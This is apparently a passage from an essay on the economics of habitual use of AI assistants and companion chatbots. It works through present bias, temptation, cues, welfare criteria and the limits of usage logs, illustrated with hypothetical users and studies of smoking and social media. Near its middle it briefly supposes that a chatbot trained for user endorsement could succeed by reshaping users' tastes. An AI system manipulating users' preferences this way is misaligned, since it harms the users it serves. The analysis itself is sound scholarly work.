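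Suppose a woman who has just moved to a new city starts talking to an assistant every evening and plans to stop in spring, once she has made friends. The winter's conversations are worth 6 units to her. If she felt in spring as she does now, she would lose 2 units by stopping, but the habit will have raised that loss to 8. If her prediction falls halfway between the two, she expects to lose 5 and come out 1 ahead. She ends up 2 behind, even though she did not discount the future and stopped on the day she had planned. She would not have paid for a lock on the app in autumn because she saw no need for one. Accurate information about how the habit grows would have helped her more.

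The same bias can keep people from quitting. A smoker with a strong craving may assume that life without cigarettes will always feel as it does on the first day. Chaloupka and colleagues tested this by offering randomly chosen smokers extra rewards for abstaining during the second month. These smokers were more willing to abstain in the third month as well, but beforehand they had expected almost no lasting effect. Projection bias predicts this mistake, but it also predicts that the mistake should shrink once the smokers have lived through the change. But at the end of the second month, their valuations still implied no benefit, and perhaps a slight harm. Chaloupka and colleagues concluded that a simple model of projection bias doesn't fit their results.

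### The cost of resisting

In the models so far, an option that a person turns down does her no harm. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer dropped this assumption in 2001. In their theory, each option has a value that the person judges in advance, and it may also be tempting, meaning that it has an immediate pull that is not part of that value. If she chooses anything other than the most tempting option, she suffers a loss equal to how much more tempting that option was than the one she chose.

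Suppose a user judges in advance that a late session is worth −2 and going to bed is worth 0. The session has a pull of 1, and bed has none. If she goes to bed, the effort of resisting takes away 1, so she ends up at −1. If she stays up, she has nothing to resist and ends up at −2. She therefore goes to bed, but she would still have given up as much as 1 for a lock that blocked the session, even though she would not have stayed up without it. If the pull were 5, resisting would leave her at −5, so she would stay up and end up at −2. In both cases she does what she expected to do and makes no mistake.

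This woman pays for a lock to avoid having to resist, whereas a present-biased person pays only for a lock that changes his behaviour. Her usage log looks the same as that of someone with no interest in the assistant. A company could therefore make people worse off by showing them a tempting button, even if they never press it, and no measure of overuse would detect this harm.

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine reached similar conclusions in 2006 by modelling a person as a patient planner who can, with effort, restrain a series of impulsive selves. If the effort grows disproportionately with the restraint needed, a person who could resist either of two temptations alone may give in when she faces both together, or when she is also concentrating on something difficult. She would benefit from facing fewer temptations at once, and from facing them when she isn't concentrating on something else.

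### Cues and the "hot" mode

Bernheim and Rangel (2002), in *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes*, object that none of these theories explains why addicts sometimes call their choice a mistake while they are making it. At ten past ten, a present-biased Daniel wants to go on and would say so, whereas the person they describe would say he wants to stop but goes on anyway.

Bernheim and Rangel propose that a person can be in one of two modes. In the "cold" mode he considers every option and consequence, including the chance that he will lose control later. In the "hot" mode he uses an addictive substance whatever his preferences, because his attention has narrowed to the substance and the high. Cues, such as a place where he used to take it, can switch him from cold to hot, and the more he has used in the past, the more likely this is. In the published version of the theory, *Addiction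 and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004), they stress that addicts understand this susceptibility and manage it.

Suppose a man in the cold mode is deciding whether to mute his notifications. If he leaves them on, he has a 60 per cent chance of a late session that leaves him 2 units worse off, so his expected loss is 1.2. Muting them reduces the chance to 20 per cent and the expected loss to 0.4, but he misses some useful messages, a further loss of 0.5. He mutes them because his total expected loss falls from 1.2 to 0.9.

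Bernheim and Rangel note that drug treatment programmes advise people to move away from places where they used to take drugs. They also suggest that the soldiers who gave up heroin after Vietnam did so because they met fewer cues at home, whereas Becker and Murphy thought the soldiers' habits had stayed below a threshold. Attention seems to matter too. A recovering addict with a strong craving is less likely to give in if someone reminds him of consequences he already knows about, which would be odd if he had already weighed them.

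Taxes work poorly against use in the hot mode, because a person who will buy at any price just ends up poorer. Bernheim and Rangel show that subsidising an addictive substance can be the best policy even when people use too much of it, as a kind of insurance against a loss of control they can't prevent. They also find that a ban can work better than a tax in the same circumstances. Smokers do respond to prices, which Bernheim and Rangel attribute to decisions made in the cold mode.

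It is a strong assumption that people can enter a mode in which their preferences have no influence at all. This seems plausible when Daniel picks up his phone, but less plausible during two hours of arguing about the Roman Republic, unless each answer acts as a new cue.

### Wanting without liking

The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed in 1993 that addiction separates liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it. The two normally go together. On their account, repeated drug use makes the brain's dopamine system increasingly sensitive to the drug and its cues, so wanting grows while liking may stay the same or fade. Animal experiments support the distinction. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine stopped seeking food but still showed the usual facial signs of pleasure when researchers put sugar solution in their mouths.

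Bernheim and Rangel cite a review of the neurobiology of addiction in which some human addicts similarly describe their continued use as an attempt, often unsuccessful, to recover highs they remember.

The example of the late session assumes that Daniel gets 10 units of pleasure at night. If he wanted the session more than he liked it, he might act as if he were about to get 10 units but get only 3. The session would then be a bad choice even at the moment he makes it. The company's data would also look different. Present bias is compatible with high ratings, because the person enjoys what he is doing. When someone keeps returning to a product he no longer likes, his ratings should fall while his use stays high. Daniel enjoys the answers as much as Ruth does, so this mechanism doesn't describe him. The theory came from research on drugs, and heavy use of an app is not enough to show that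 the same process is at work.

### How the remedies differ

A lock would help with some of these problems but do little for others, partly because many people who need one would not ask for it.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Would the person pay for a commitment device? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias, sophisticated | Immediate payoffs get extra weight, and the person knows it | Yes, if it would change what they do | Locks and limits that users set in advance; a tax |
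| Present bias, naive | The same, but the person expects to stop unaided | No | Limits on by default; a tax; feedback comparing plans with behaviour |
| Costly self-control | Resisting a tempting option is itself unpleasant | Yes, even for options they would resist | Removing the option or keeping it out of sight |
| Cue-triggered mistakes | A cue sets off use whatever the person prefers | Yes, when in the cold mode | Fewer cues; timely reminders; treatment |
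| Projection bias | The person expects future tastes to resemble present ones | Usually not | Information about how habits grow and fade |
| Wanting without liking | The drive to use outgrows the pleasure | Only if they notice the gap | Fewer cues; asking about enjoyment separately from use |

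## Whose judgement defines the user's welfare

Anyone who says that Daniel uses the assistant too much is siding with some of his judgements against others. Choosing between them is easy in his case because his plan at nine o'clock agrees with his regret in the morning. A third hypothetical user, Helen, is harder to judge. She spends most evenings with a companion chatbot, a program that converses as a friend or partner would. Every afternoon she plans to read a novel that evening, but after supper she opens the chatbot instead and enjoys the conversation. When her sister asks about it at the weekend, Helen says the time was well spent.

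Helen's use goes beyond what she chose in advance, but she endorses the result on reflection. Whether it is compulsive depends on whether we judge it by her earlier choice or her later endorsement.

In *Behavioral Public Economics*, Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018) describe three broad accounts of well-being: pleasure and the absence of pain, getting what one wants, and having things that are good whether or not one wants them. Someone who holds the last view might rank novels above chatbots for Helen without asking her. Most economists would let her judge, but her judgement varies with when and how they ask.

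### The plan made in advance

Gruber and Koszegi's cigarette tax relies on the long-run criterion, which measures welfare by the plan a person makes before any payoff is immediate. In the model of present bias, this means setting β to 1. Suppose chatting is worth 10 units to Helen that night, while reading is worth 6 that night and another 6 over the following days. If her β is 0.6, she values reading at 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 9.6 in the evening, so she chats. By the long-run criterion, reading is worth 12, so she loses 2 units each evening she chats. Her remark at the weekend doesn't change this result, because the model doesn't include how she feels about the past.

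One argument for the plan is that on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday Helen would choose reading for Thursday, and she disagrees only on Thursday evening. But her earlier judgements could all share the same mistake. Bernheim and Taubinsky point out that the same choices would also fit if people were happiest living in the moment and over-intellectualised when they plan. They suggest that some economists may favour the long-run criterion out of "type-A paternalism", with successful workaholics imposing their own values on others. A defender could reply that Daniel's wish for enough sleep is not austere. That is fair, but it defends his plan by its content rather than by when he made it.

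Helen's choice of a lock would not show which of the two points of view to adopt, because she would have to make it before the evening began, when she already favours reading. Bernheim and Taubinsky argue that using such a choice as the test assumes the conclusion.

### Choices that do not conflict

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) count one option as better for a person than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available. Helen chooses reading over the chatbot in the afternoon and the chatbot over reading in the evening, so by this test neither is better for her.

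Small payments can help narrow down how much better or worse chatting is for her than reading. Suppose that in the afternoon she plans to read but would switch to the chatbot for anything over £3, and that in the evening she wants to chat but would switch to reading for anything over £2. Chatting plus £4 is then better for her than reading, because she would choose it at both times. Reading plus £3 is better than chatting for the same reason. An evening with the chatbot is therefore worth between £3 less and £2 more to her than an evening of reading.

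This criterion has a strong formal defence. Bernheim and Taubinsky explain that it is the only one that meets three conditions: its rankings never run in a circle, they agree with every choice that a person makes consistently, and they never count a choice as a mistake if the analyst has already accepted it as sound. But it is so cautious that it misses real harm. Daniel's choices conflict just as Helen's do, and his regret is not a choice, so the criterion does not settle whether his late nights are bad for him either.

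### Choices cleared of mistakes

An analyst who wants a firmer answer needs grounds for ignoring some choices. Bernheim and Taubinsky would ignore a choice if the person decides differently in another setting and made that choice because she misunderstood the options or their results, despite having information to the contrary. They do not treat weakness of will as a mistake in itself, because an observer would first have to know which of her aims is really hers.

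Daniel may fail this test. If he carries on because he believes each time that he will stop after the next answer, he is ignoring a month of evidence. If he would go to bed when reminded of that evidence, carrying on was a mistake.

Helen might be making a mistake at either time of day. In the evening she may think she has chatted for 20 minutes when it has been two hours. In the afternoon she may forget that she is too tired after supper to follow a novel, in which case her plan to read is mistaken and the chatbot is better for her. If she understands both options at both times, her afternoon and evening judgements still conflict.

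### Happiness as it is felt

The psychologist Kahneman proposed returning to experience as the measure of welfare. Researchers using his approach ask people how they feel at many moments and combine the answers. Suppose Helen's mood averages 7 out of 10 during three hours with the chatbot and 6 during three hours with a novel, which puts the chatbot ahead by 3 point-hours. If her mood is then 0.3 points lower through the 14 waking hours of the next day than it would have been after the novel, she loses 4.2 point-hours, and reading comes out ahead. So even someone who cares only about happiness can't judge the chatbot by enjoyment during the session alone.

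Adding up the mood reports also assumes that an hour tomorrow counts as much as an hour tonight, which the reports cannot show. Asking Helen for one overall judgement would avoid the addition, but a question about the chatbot could easily make her overrate it, because people exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. Kahneman called this a focusing illusion.

People also care about things that don't affect how they feel. Bernheim and Taubinsky imagine a forgetful vegan who would enjoy her vegetables more in butter and would forget having eaten it. She still chooses oil, and it seems wrong to call that a mistake. Similarly, Helen might care whether anyone at the other end understands her, even if she would feel the same either way.

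### Desires endorsed on reflection

In 1971 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from wanting to be moved by that desire. His unwilling addict takes the drug but wishes that his desire to abstain would win. His willing addict is just as dependent, but is content with the craving and would try to renew it if it faded. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but his distinction can also help in judging a user's welfare. Someone who keeps using a recommender while wishing that their desire to stop would win resembles the unwilling addict.

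Helen seems closer to the willing one, though her remark at the weekend is weak evidence. She endorsed how she had spent her time, which is different from endorsing the desire behind it. She may be glad she had the conversations and still wish she wanted to read more.

Critics such as the philosopher Gary Watson objected that a desire about desires is just another desire, with no special authority. Frankfurt answered that a person can commit herself to a desire so decisively that no further question about it remains. Many people have probably never made such a commitment about how they spend their evenings.

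| Standard | Helen | Daniel | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan made in advance | Overuse | Overuse | Choices or intentions recorded beforehand |
| Choices that do not conflict | No verdict | No verdict | The same choice at several times, with small payments |
| Choices cleared of mistakes | No verdict, unless she misunderstands something | Overuse, if a reminder would stop him | The same, plus tests of what the person understands and expects |
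| Experienced happiness | Depends on her mood the next day | Overuse, if tiredness outweighs the evening's pleasure | Repeated mood reports, including on evenings without the product |
| Endorsement on reflection | Probably not overuse | Overuse | Questions asked well after the session |

Researchers can measure users' plans and choices fairly directly. They can also measure experienced happiness in principle, but people have to decide for themselves what a rating of 7 means. Researchers can easily ask users whether they endorse their own use, but the answers are hard to verify.

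### Is there a consistent person underneath?

Economists who correct people's choices for error often describe the result as what the person truly prefers. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and they see no psychological evidence for such an agent.

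One of their examples is an experiment in which students valued a coffee mug. The median was $7.12 among students who already had the mug and could sell it, but $3.12 among those choosing between the mug and money. The difference looks irrational, but nothing shows which figure is the mistake. They also imagine a man with unlimited information, intelligence and self-control who chooses between cake and fruit. If his reasons don't settle which is better, he can take whichever is at the front of the counter without making an error in reasoning. Helen may likewise choose the chatbot when her phone is on the table and the novel when the book is. Correcting all her errors would then reveal no hidden preference for either.

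Defenders have tried to do without the inner agent. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, bases purification on structural rationality, or whether a person's attitudes fit together, not on how she reasons. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, starts from the desires behind a choice, such as Helen's wishes for company and for a good story, and counts the choice as a mistake if it serves those desires badly. If the desires do not determine which option is better for her, her choices may vary and her welfare is indeterminate, as Bernheim and Rangel's criterion allows.

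Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, answers that a person's sense of what matters may shift with the situation as much as her choices do. If Helen cares most about company at eight in the evening and about literature at four in the afternoon, her underlying desires are no firmer a basis for judging her welfare than her plans are. The same objection applies to asking Helen what she endorses, since her answer may depend on whether her sister asks in a library or after a lonely week.

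Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, accepts that rational people should have consistent preferences, but argues that an economist cannot infer from this which preferences to assign to someone who has not yet settled on any. An analyst who assigns them anyway is likely to use her own values, for instance by erring on the side of health. This seems right about Helen, and it applies to models of recommender systems built on the deliberate self's view. Infante and colleagues would accept such models as simplifications, as long as nobody presents them as discoveries about what users really want.

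### Refusing to go beyond choice

Gul and Pesendorfer took a stricter view in 2008, arguing that economics defines welfare by choice and that acting as a therapist is not part of an economist's job. On this view, if Helen buys a lock, an economist can say that she prefers having one. If she doesn't buy one, her remark at the weekend and her mood the next day don't give the economist grounds for correcting her.

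This guards against meddling experts, but it still needs some evidence besides choices. Bernheim and Taubinsky reply that an economist must decide what a person cares about before describing her choice. Helen's choices conflict if she cares only about how she spends the evening, but they need not conflict if she also cares about what she had to turn down, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's own theory of temptation. An economist can't tell from her choices alone which description is right.

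If turning down the chatbot is itself unpleasant for Helen, as in the second description, an evening when she resists it differs from one when someone else has removed it. Without further assumptions, we therefore cannot tell from her choices between the chatbot and the novel whether she would be better off if the company closed the service at eight.

### Who overrules whom

Under the long-run criterion, a company or regulator could overrule Helen every evening and ignore what she says afterwards. Judging her welfare by experienced happiness could go further and override her plan, her choice and her values all at once. Bernheim and Rangel say their criterion "never overrules choice", but under it Daniel would get no help unless he asked.

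Correcting people's mistakes leaves their aims alone, so it seems milder, but Thoma asks why someone who defers to people about what is good for them, even when they are wrong, should not also defer to them about how to get it. Sugden adds that experts may confuse a lack of expertise with a mistake. In one study, researchers described the same investment either by its final payout or by its rate of return. When people who misunderstood compound interest valued the two descriptions differently, the researchers treated the valuation based on the payout as correct. Sugden calls this elitist, since both descriptions are accurate. An engineer could similarly assume that anyone who does not know how a chatbot works cannot validly choose to talk to it.

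Someone has to decide when a user has reflected enough for her endorsement to count, so relying on endorsement doesn't leave the judgement entirely to her, though it may seem to. If a researcher keeps asking Helen until she mentions the novel, he is using his own judgement of her welfare instead of hers.

### When the product changes the tastes

Suppose that when Helen first tried the chatbot, an evening of reading was worth 8 units to her and an evening of chatting 5. After a year of use, chatting is worth 7 and reading only 4. She no longer plans to read, she chooses the chatbot at any time of day, she misunderstands nothing and she sincerely endorses how she spends her evenings. If chatting also leaves her mood no worse the next day, all five standards now favour the chatbot, even though her evenings are worth 7 units to her and were worth 8 when she spent them reading before the change.

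In Becker and Murphy's theory this is an ordinary harmful habit, so the lost unit counts against the chatbot. But the loss is hard to detect, because she never faces a choice between reading with her old tastes and chatting with her new ones. Surveys may not help either. According to Bernheim, even ideal data could not separate a change in well-being from a change in how a person uses the rating scale.

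A change in tastes can be for the better. If the chatbot had taught Helen to enjoy conversation, and her evenings had gone from 8 to 9, she would give her sister the same answer. In the 1980s, the philosopher Jon Elster discussed a worse possibility, using the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A person who has drifted away from her friends may similarly decide that she never much liked company.

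One way to tell these cases apart is to ask how the change came about. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch propose that people lose some control over their own evaluations when others exploit flaws in their decision-making, but not when others persuade them with reasons. Infante and colleagues object that this again assumes an inner self whom only reasons can reach. Companion chatbots raise a worry that doesn't depend on such a self. If a company keeps whichever version of its chatbot people return to most, it may select for changes in users' tastes that suit the company, whether or not they suit Helen.

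Researchers could ask new users whether they would welcome such a change, or ask established users again after a month away. Neither answer would be decisive, because a newcomer may not know what she would be gaining, and a month away can also change tastes. But if both groups objected, a company could hardly rely on what its users say while they still talk to the chatbot every night.

The problem is most serious for developers who want assistants to act in ways users would endorse on reflection. A chatbot trained to gain users' endorsement can succeed either by giving Helen evenings she has good reason to value or by making her easier to please.

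## What usage records alone cannot reveal

A company that judges its users' welfare by the plans they make in advance has to find out whose late-night sessions go against those plans. Even a complete log of sessions may not show this, because a consistent planner and a person with a self-control problem can leave the same log, however long it runs.

### Two users with the same log

In the earlier example, Daniel gets 10 units of pleasure from a late session. At night the session seems worth 1.6 units to him, because he counts the next day's loss of 12 as only 8.4. Suppose Ruth, who plans consistently, gets the same pleasure but really does lose only 8.4 the next day. At night the session is worth 1.6 to her too.

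Both users pay for a late session if the company charges 1 unit, but go to bed if it charges 2. Suppose the company waives the 2-unit charge for a month, and both form a habit that makes each session 1 unit more enjoyable. When the charge returns, a session is worth 2.6 units to each of them, so both keep paying for as long as the habit lasts. Announcing future charges could also make both cut back early, which is why Gruber and Koszegi's tax test could not distinguish consistent smokers from present-biased ones.

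The original charge of 2 nevertheless hurts Ruth and helps Daniel. Ruth loses a session that was worth 1.6 to her, while Daniel avoids one that would have left him 2 units worse off by the standard of his own plan. *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* (Gruber and Mullainathan, 2002) describes the same difficulty with smoking. Smokers buy less when a tax raises the price, which fits both a theory in which the tax hurts them and one in which it helps them.

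### Patience and payoffs

Economists often analyse records like these with a model in which a person values each option by its immediate payoff plus the discounted value of what follows. They then estimate the payoffs and discount factor that best fit her choices. John Rust showed in 1994 that choices alone cannot determine the discount factor in such models, and Magnac and Thesmar developed the result further in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002).

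Suppose a man stays up with an assistant on half of all nights, which suggests that continuing and stopping are worth about the same to him. Suppose we also know that a late session makes his next day 10 units worse. The session must then give him 9 units of pleasure if his discount factor is 0.9, or 5 units if it is 0.5. Both explanations fit every night in the log, but they lead to different predictions. If he took a job with a later start and the harm fell to 5 units, a session would be worth 4.5 units more than stopping if his discount factor is 0.9, but only 2.5 units more if it is 0.5.

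An analyst can make progress by finding something that changes the future payoff but not the present one. When the next day is a public holiday, the man can sleep in, but the session is presumably no more fun than usual. If he stays up much more often on those nights, he must care a good deal about the next day. But Abbring and Daljord (2020) showed that a restriction of this kind need not yield a single discount factor. Suppose a choice brings 10 units tomorrow and takes away 10 the day after, and a person acts as if the two together were worth 2.1 today. A discount factor of 0.3 fits, since 3 − 0.9 = 2.1, and so does 0.7, since 7 − 4.9 = 2.1.

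Researchers therefore usually fix the discount factor at a plausible value in advance. Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) note that, until recently, most positive results were about recovering people's payoffs when the rest of the model was already known. Present bias adds another unknown, β. An analyst who sets β to 1 will conclude that Daniel loses only 8.4 units the next day and will count his late nights as a benefit.

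### When people change their minds

A company could also record what its users plan to do. Researchers do something similar in experiments where people choose in advance and then choose again when the time comes. In a 1998 experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, about half the participants chose a healthy snack for the following week. When the researchers unexpectedly let them choose again a week later, only about 20 per cent chose one. Many economists have taken such results as evidence of time inconsistency.

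Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that people with consistent preferences can choose a healthy snack in advance and an unhealthy one on the day. In their example, a person prefers the unhealthy snack by 1 unit on four days out of five. On the fifth she has eaten too much and prefers the healthy one by 5 units. If she has to choose before she knows which kind of day it will be, the unhealthy snack is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 units compared with the healthy one, so she picks the healthy one. Suppose that 38 per cent of people choose in advance without knowing how they will feel, and the rest already know. About half of all people then choose the healthy snack in advance and 20 per cent choose it on the day, and everyone who switches moves to the unhealthy snack.

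A user's late nights could follow the same pattern. He usually enjoys a late session, but one night in five he is so tired that it would do him real harm. If he has to decide in advance, he will plan to stop, but he will then continue on four nights out of five. He would also refuse a lock, because deciding on the night gives him 0.8 units on average and the lock would give him nothing.

Strack and Taubinsky prove a general version of this for options on a single scale, such as minutes of use. They assume that, at the time of use, each person has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it. If the analyst knows the person's full ranking in advance, consistency is ruled out only when the person ranks one option above another beforehand and then reverses that ranking every time. Strack and Taubinsky know of no experiment of this kind that found such a pattern.

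Daniel would fail this test because he overruns his plan every night. A real user who kept to his plan one night in thirty would pass it, but his plans would make sense only if that one night were more than 29 times as harmful to him as an ordinary session was good. An analyst could reasonably find this implausible and conclude that he is inconsistent, but she would be relying on a judgement about his payoffs as well as his choices.

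The strength of the bias is just as hard to estimate. In another of Strack and Taubinsky's examples, a person plans to divide a task equally between two dates, but on the first date she does only 45 per cent of it on average. The usual assumptions imply a β of 0.82 or 0.67, depending on how quickly the work becomes tiring. Other assumptions about what she learned in the meantime fit the data equally well and give values from 0.15 to 8.17. A value above 1 would mean that she puts extra weight on the future.

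Even within a week, people may learn enough about their tastes to change their choices. Strack and Taubinsky cite a food experiment that measured people's tendency to switch to unhealthier food on two occasions. The correlation between the two measurements was only 0.2 to 0.33, so stable differences between people explained at most 11 per cent of the variation. Carelessness may explain some of the rest, but a fixed β can explain little of it.

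Researchers can learn more by asking people to value both choices in money, paid or received later. Suppose that, when asked in advance, the woman choosing a snack would give up $1 to get the healthy one. On the day, she would give up $1 for the unhealthy snack four times out of five, and $5 for the healthy one the fifth time. On average, the healthy snack is then worth only $0.20 more to her than the unhealthy one. If she were consistent and judged the odds correctly, the average would be $1. This method works only if money is worth the same to her whether or not she is hungry, a reasonable assumption for a few dollars paid some time later.

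### Wants and mistakes

Machine learning researchers have tried to build systems that learn what people want by watching what they do. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that behaviour alone is not enough for this. They describe a person by a reward function, which gives how valuable each action is to her in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and any reward function will fit it when paired with a suitable planner.

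When Daniel keeps typing at ten past ten, he may value continuing and do whatever he values most. He may instead value stopping and always do the opposite of what he values most, or he may value nothing and type purely out of routine. Watching him for longer would not show which explanation is right, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what he would do in every situation.

We cannot choose between these three explanations by picking the simplest, because all of them are about as simple as an explanation of his behaviour can be. A more realistic account, in which Daniel wants to sleep but gives too much weight to the present, has to state how strong each of his biases is and when it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes the account more complex, though this is a conjecture they have not proved. They do show that reversing both the values and the planner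 in any account gives another that is about equally simple, in which the person wants the opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand. Bob can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and expect to win because the odds favor her. Or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by losing, and call because his confidence suggests that he has the better cards. We could normally find out which by watching how she plays when she knows what Bob holds, but they point out that this would already require us to assume a great deal about how people pursue their aims.

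People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and largely agree on them, so it can still be possible to know what Daniel wants, but that knowledge has to come partly from somewhere other than his behaviour. His remark at nine o'clock that he will stop in ten minutes is also evidence of what he wants only if we assume that people usually mean such remarks. Engineers who train a system on clicks make an assumption too, usually that people's choices reveal their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a system could show people manipulative adverts and infer from the resulting sales that they really like the product.

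### A test on Russian smokers

With stronger assumptions, economists can test for inconsistency in ordinary records of consumption. Piccoli and Tiezzi, whose result for Russian smokers was discussed earlier, added present bias to a version of Becker and Murphy's theory in which the effects of smoking last more than a year. In this version, smoking this year depends on smoking last year and next year, and on prices in all three years.

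If smokers are consistent, the effect of next year's price should equal the effect of last year's price multiplied by the discount factor. The effects of next year's and last year's smoking should differ by the same factor. Present bias lowers the ratio for smoking but leaves the ratio for prices unchanged, so comparing the two gives an upper limit for β. Using annual survey data on 4,675 smokers between 2006 and 2018, they found:

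- Ratio for smoking: 0.399 / 0.407 = 0.98
- Ratio for prices: 0.0306 / 0.0309 = 0.99
- Upper limit for β: 0.98 / 0.99 = 0.99

The difference from 1 was not statistically significant (p = 0.991), but this does not mean there is a 99 per cent probability that smokers are consistent. The test could easily have missed a bias, because the standard errors of the two price effects are about half as large as the effects themselves. If nothing else changed, the upper limit would fall to about 0.68 if the effect of next year's price were one standard error higher, and rise to 1.8 if it were one standard error lower.

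The result also depends on the form of the model. Piccoli and Tiezzi assume quadratic utility, which makes the demand equation linear. They also assume that a smoker's tastes change from year to year only through the habit, and that any inconsistent smokers are naive. Their equation doesn't describe a sophisticated smoker, who would take her later selves' choices into account when making her own.

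The theory concerns how much a person plans to smoke next year, but the survey recorded only how much she went on to smoke. Piccoli and Tiezzi (2023), in *Eggs When Young, Chicken When Old*, treat the difference as measurement error and adjust their method for it. For a naive smoker, however, that difference is what a test for self-control problems should detect.

In that later study they again found no present bias, either in adults or in smokers aged 21 and under. The young smokers discounted the future far more heavily, though, with an annual discount factor of 0.54 compared with 0.97 for adults. Piccoli and Tiezzi suggest that annual data may be too coarse to detect present bias, which concerns the difference between now and a little later. They contrast their findings with Blow, Browning and Crawford's study of quarterly spending by Spanish households. In that study, consistent discounting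 could explain the choices of only 2 per cent of households, while a model with present bias could explain 45 per cent. The second model includes consistent discounting as a special case, so it had to fit at least as many households, but the gap is large. More than half of the households fitted neither model.

### Whether a tax makes smokers happier

Gruber and Mullainathan looked at how smokers feel instead of how much they smoke. If a smoker whose preferences are consistent over time would be better off smoking less, she would already have cut down, so a tax can only make her worse off. A smoker who knows she has present bias may be better off with a tax, because it discourages her from smoking later. Evidence that taxes make smokers happier would therefore count against rational addiction.

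Researchers studying cigarette taxes used surveys that had asked Americans since 1973, and Canadians since 1985, how happy they were. They estimated each person's probability of smoking from characteristics such as age, income and education, then checked whether likely smokers became happier relative to unlikely ones when their state or province raised its tax. They did not compare current smokers with nonsmokers because a tax can change who smokes.

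Each extra cent of cigarette tax reduced the share of likely smokers who were unhappy by 0.156 percentage points in the United States and 0.048 points in Canada. Gruber and Mullainathan call the effects surprisingly large. By their estimates, a 50-cent tax would improve a likely smoker's happiness in the United States as much as moving from the poorest quarter of the population to the richest, and cutting smoking by 60 per cent would eliminate smokers' unhappiness.

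That is hard to believe, and it suggests that the estimates include something besides the tax. The result barely changed when Gruber and Mullainathan allowed for taxes on beer and petrol, sales taxes and differing trends between states. But Rees-Jones and Rozema found that cigarette taxes tend to rise alongside anti-smoking campaigns and restrictions. Those measures affect likely smokers more than other people, so comparing the two groups would not remove their influence.

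Even a precise result would distinguish between only some of the theories. If a tax made smokers happier, they might have had a self-control problem, or they might just have underestimated the harm of smoking. If it made them no happier, the theory of rational addiction could still be wrong. A naive smoker thinks she will stick to her plans, so she sees the tax only as a cost. A tax also wouldn't help someone who smokes in response to cues whatever the price, or someone who finds it unpleasant to resist a cigarette she can still afford.

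### Observations that could separate the accounts

Researchers can learn more than usage logs show, for example by asking people how much they value an incentive to use a product less. Suppose a researcher offers a woman £10 for each evening next month that she does not use an AI assistant, and she expects the offer to raise the share of evenings she goes without it from 40 to 60 per cent. If she is consistent, the offer is worth between £4 and £6 an evening to her, because she would earn an average of £4 without changing her habits and expects to earn £6 with the change. If she values it at £8, she probably wants help using the assistant less as well as the money.

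Combining several observations helps because they have different weaknesses. Someone whose tastes vary from night to night has good reason to depart from her plans, but also to refuse a lock. If she overruns her plans and pays for the lock, changing tastes are a less convincing explanation. Strack and Taubinsky caution that even this combination does not give a reliable estimate of β. Some people buy restrictions by mistake, and others who would benefit from one refuse it to stay flexible.

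| Observation | Consistent planner | Person with a self-control problem | What else could produce the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices made in advance, compared with choices at the time | Differ only when she learns something or her circumstances change | Shift towards more use when the time comes | New information or changing tastes; misjudging how long things take |
| Paying for a commitment device | Pays nothing for the restriction itself | Pays if she foresees the problem; refuses if she is naive | Payment: confusion, or a wish to please the researcher. Refusal: a wish to stay flexible |
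| Forecasts of her own use | Correct on average | Too low if she is naive; correct if she is sophisticated | General optimism; projection bias; stating a goal instead of a forecast |
| Value placed on a future incentive to use less | No more than the money she expects to earn | More than that if she wants help; if she is naive, too much because she expects to earn more than she will | Enjoying a challenge; misunderstanding the offer. Dislike of risk could hide the effect |
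| Regret afterwards | Only when she learns something new, such as that the product harms her more than most people | Recurs even when she has learned nothing new | A passing mood; bad luck; a feeling that she ought to disapprove |

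## Experiments with time limits, payments and forecasts

In a 2020 experiment, Allcott and colleagues collected forecasts, self-imposed limits and valuations of an incentive from the same group of social media users. They published the results in 2022 as *Digital Addiction*, and their policy brief draws on the experiment. Ruru Hoong's *Self Control and Smartphone Use* (2021) was an important forerunner. In a smaller experiment, Hoong encouraged people to adopt tools for limiting their phone use, then compared their actual use with their predicted and ideal use. The results pointed to significant self-control problems. Allcott and colleagues added a temporary payment, which let them measure habit separately from self-control.

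### Two treatments on two thousand phones

The researchers recruited American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram adverts that did not mention phones or social media. Each participant installed an app that recorded which program was on the screen every five seconds. The experiment covered six kinds of app that participants found especially tempting: Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. In the three weeks before the treatments began, the average participant spent 153 minutes a day on these, almost half of their total phone time.

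The next 12 weeks consisted of four three-week periods. A random quarter of participants learned at the start that they would receive a bonus during the second period. It paid $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use, up to $150, which works out to $2.50 for each hour given up. The benchmark was their earlier use, rounded up to a whole hour, so they could not raise the payment by using the apps more while they waited.

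A separate random draw gave 60 per cent of participants a tool for setting a daily time limit on any app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. When the time ran out, the app closed, and most users could reopen it only after a delay of up to 20 minutes, or not at all. Setting a limit was optional and unpaid. Of the 2,048 people who learned which treatments they would get, 1,933 stayed to the end.

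| Observation | Result | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Use while the bonus was in force | 56 minutes a day lower (39%) | Sensitivity to price |
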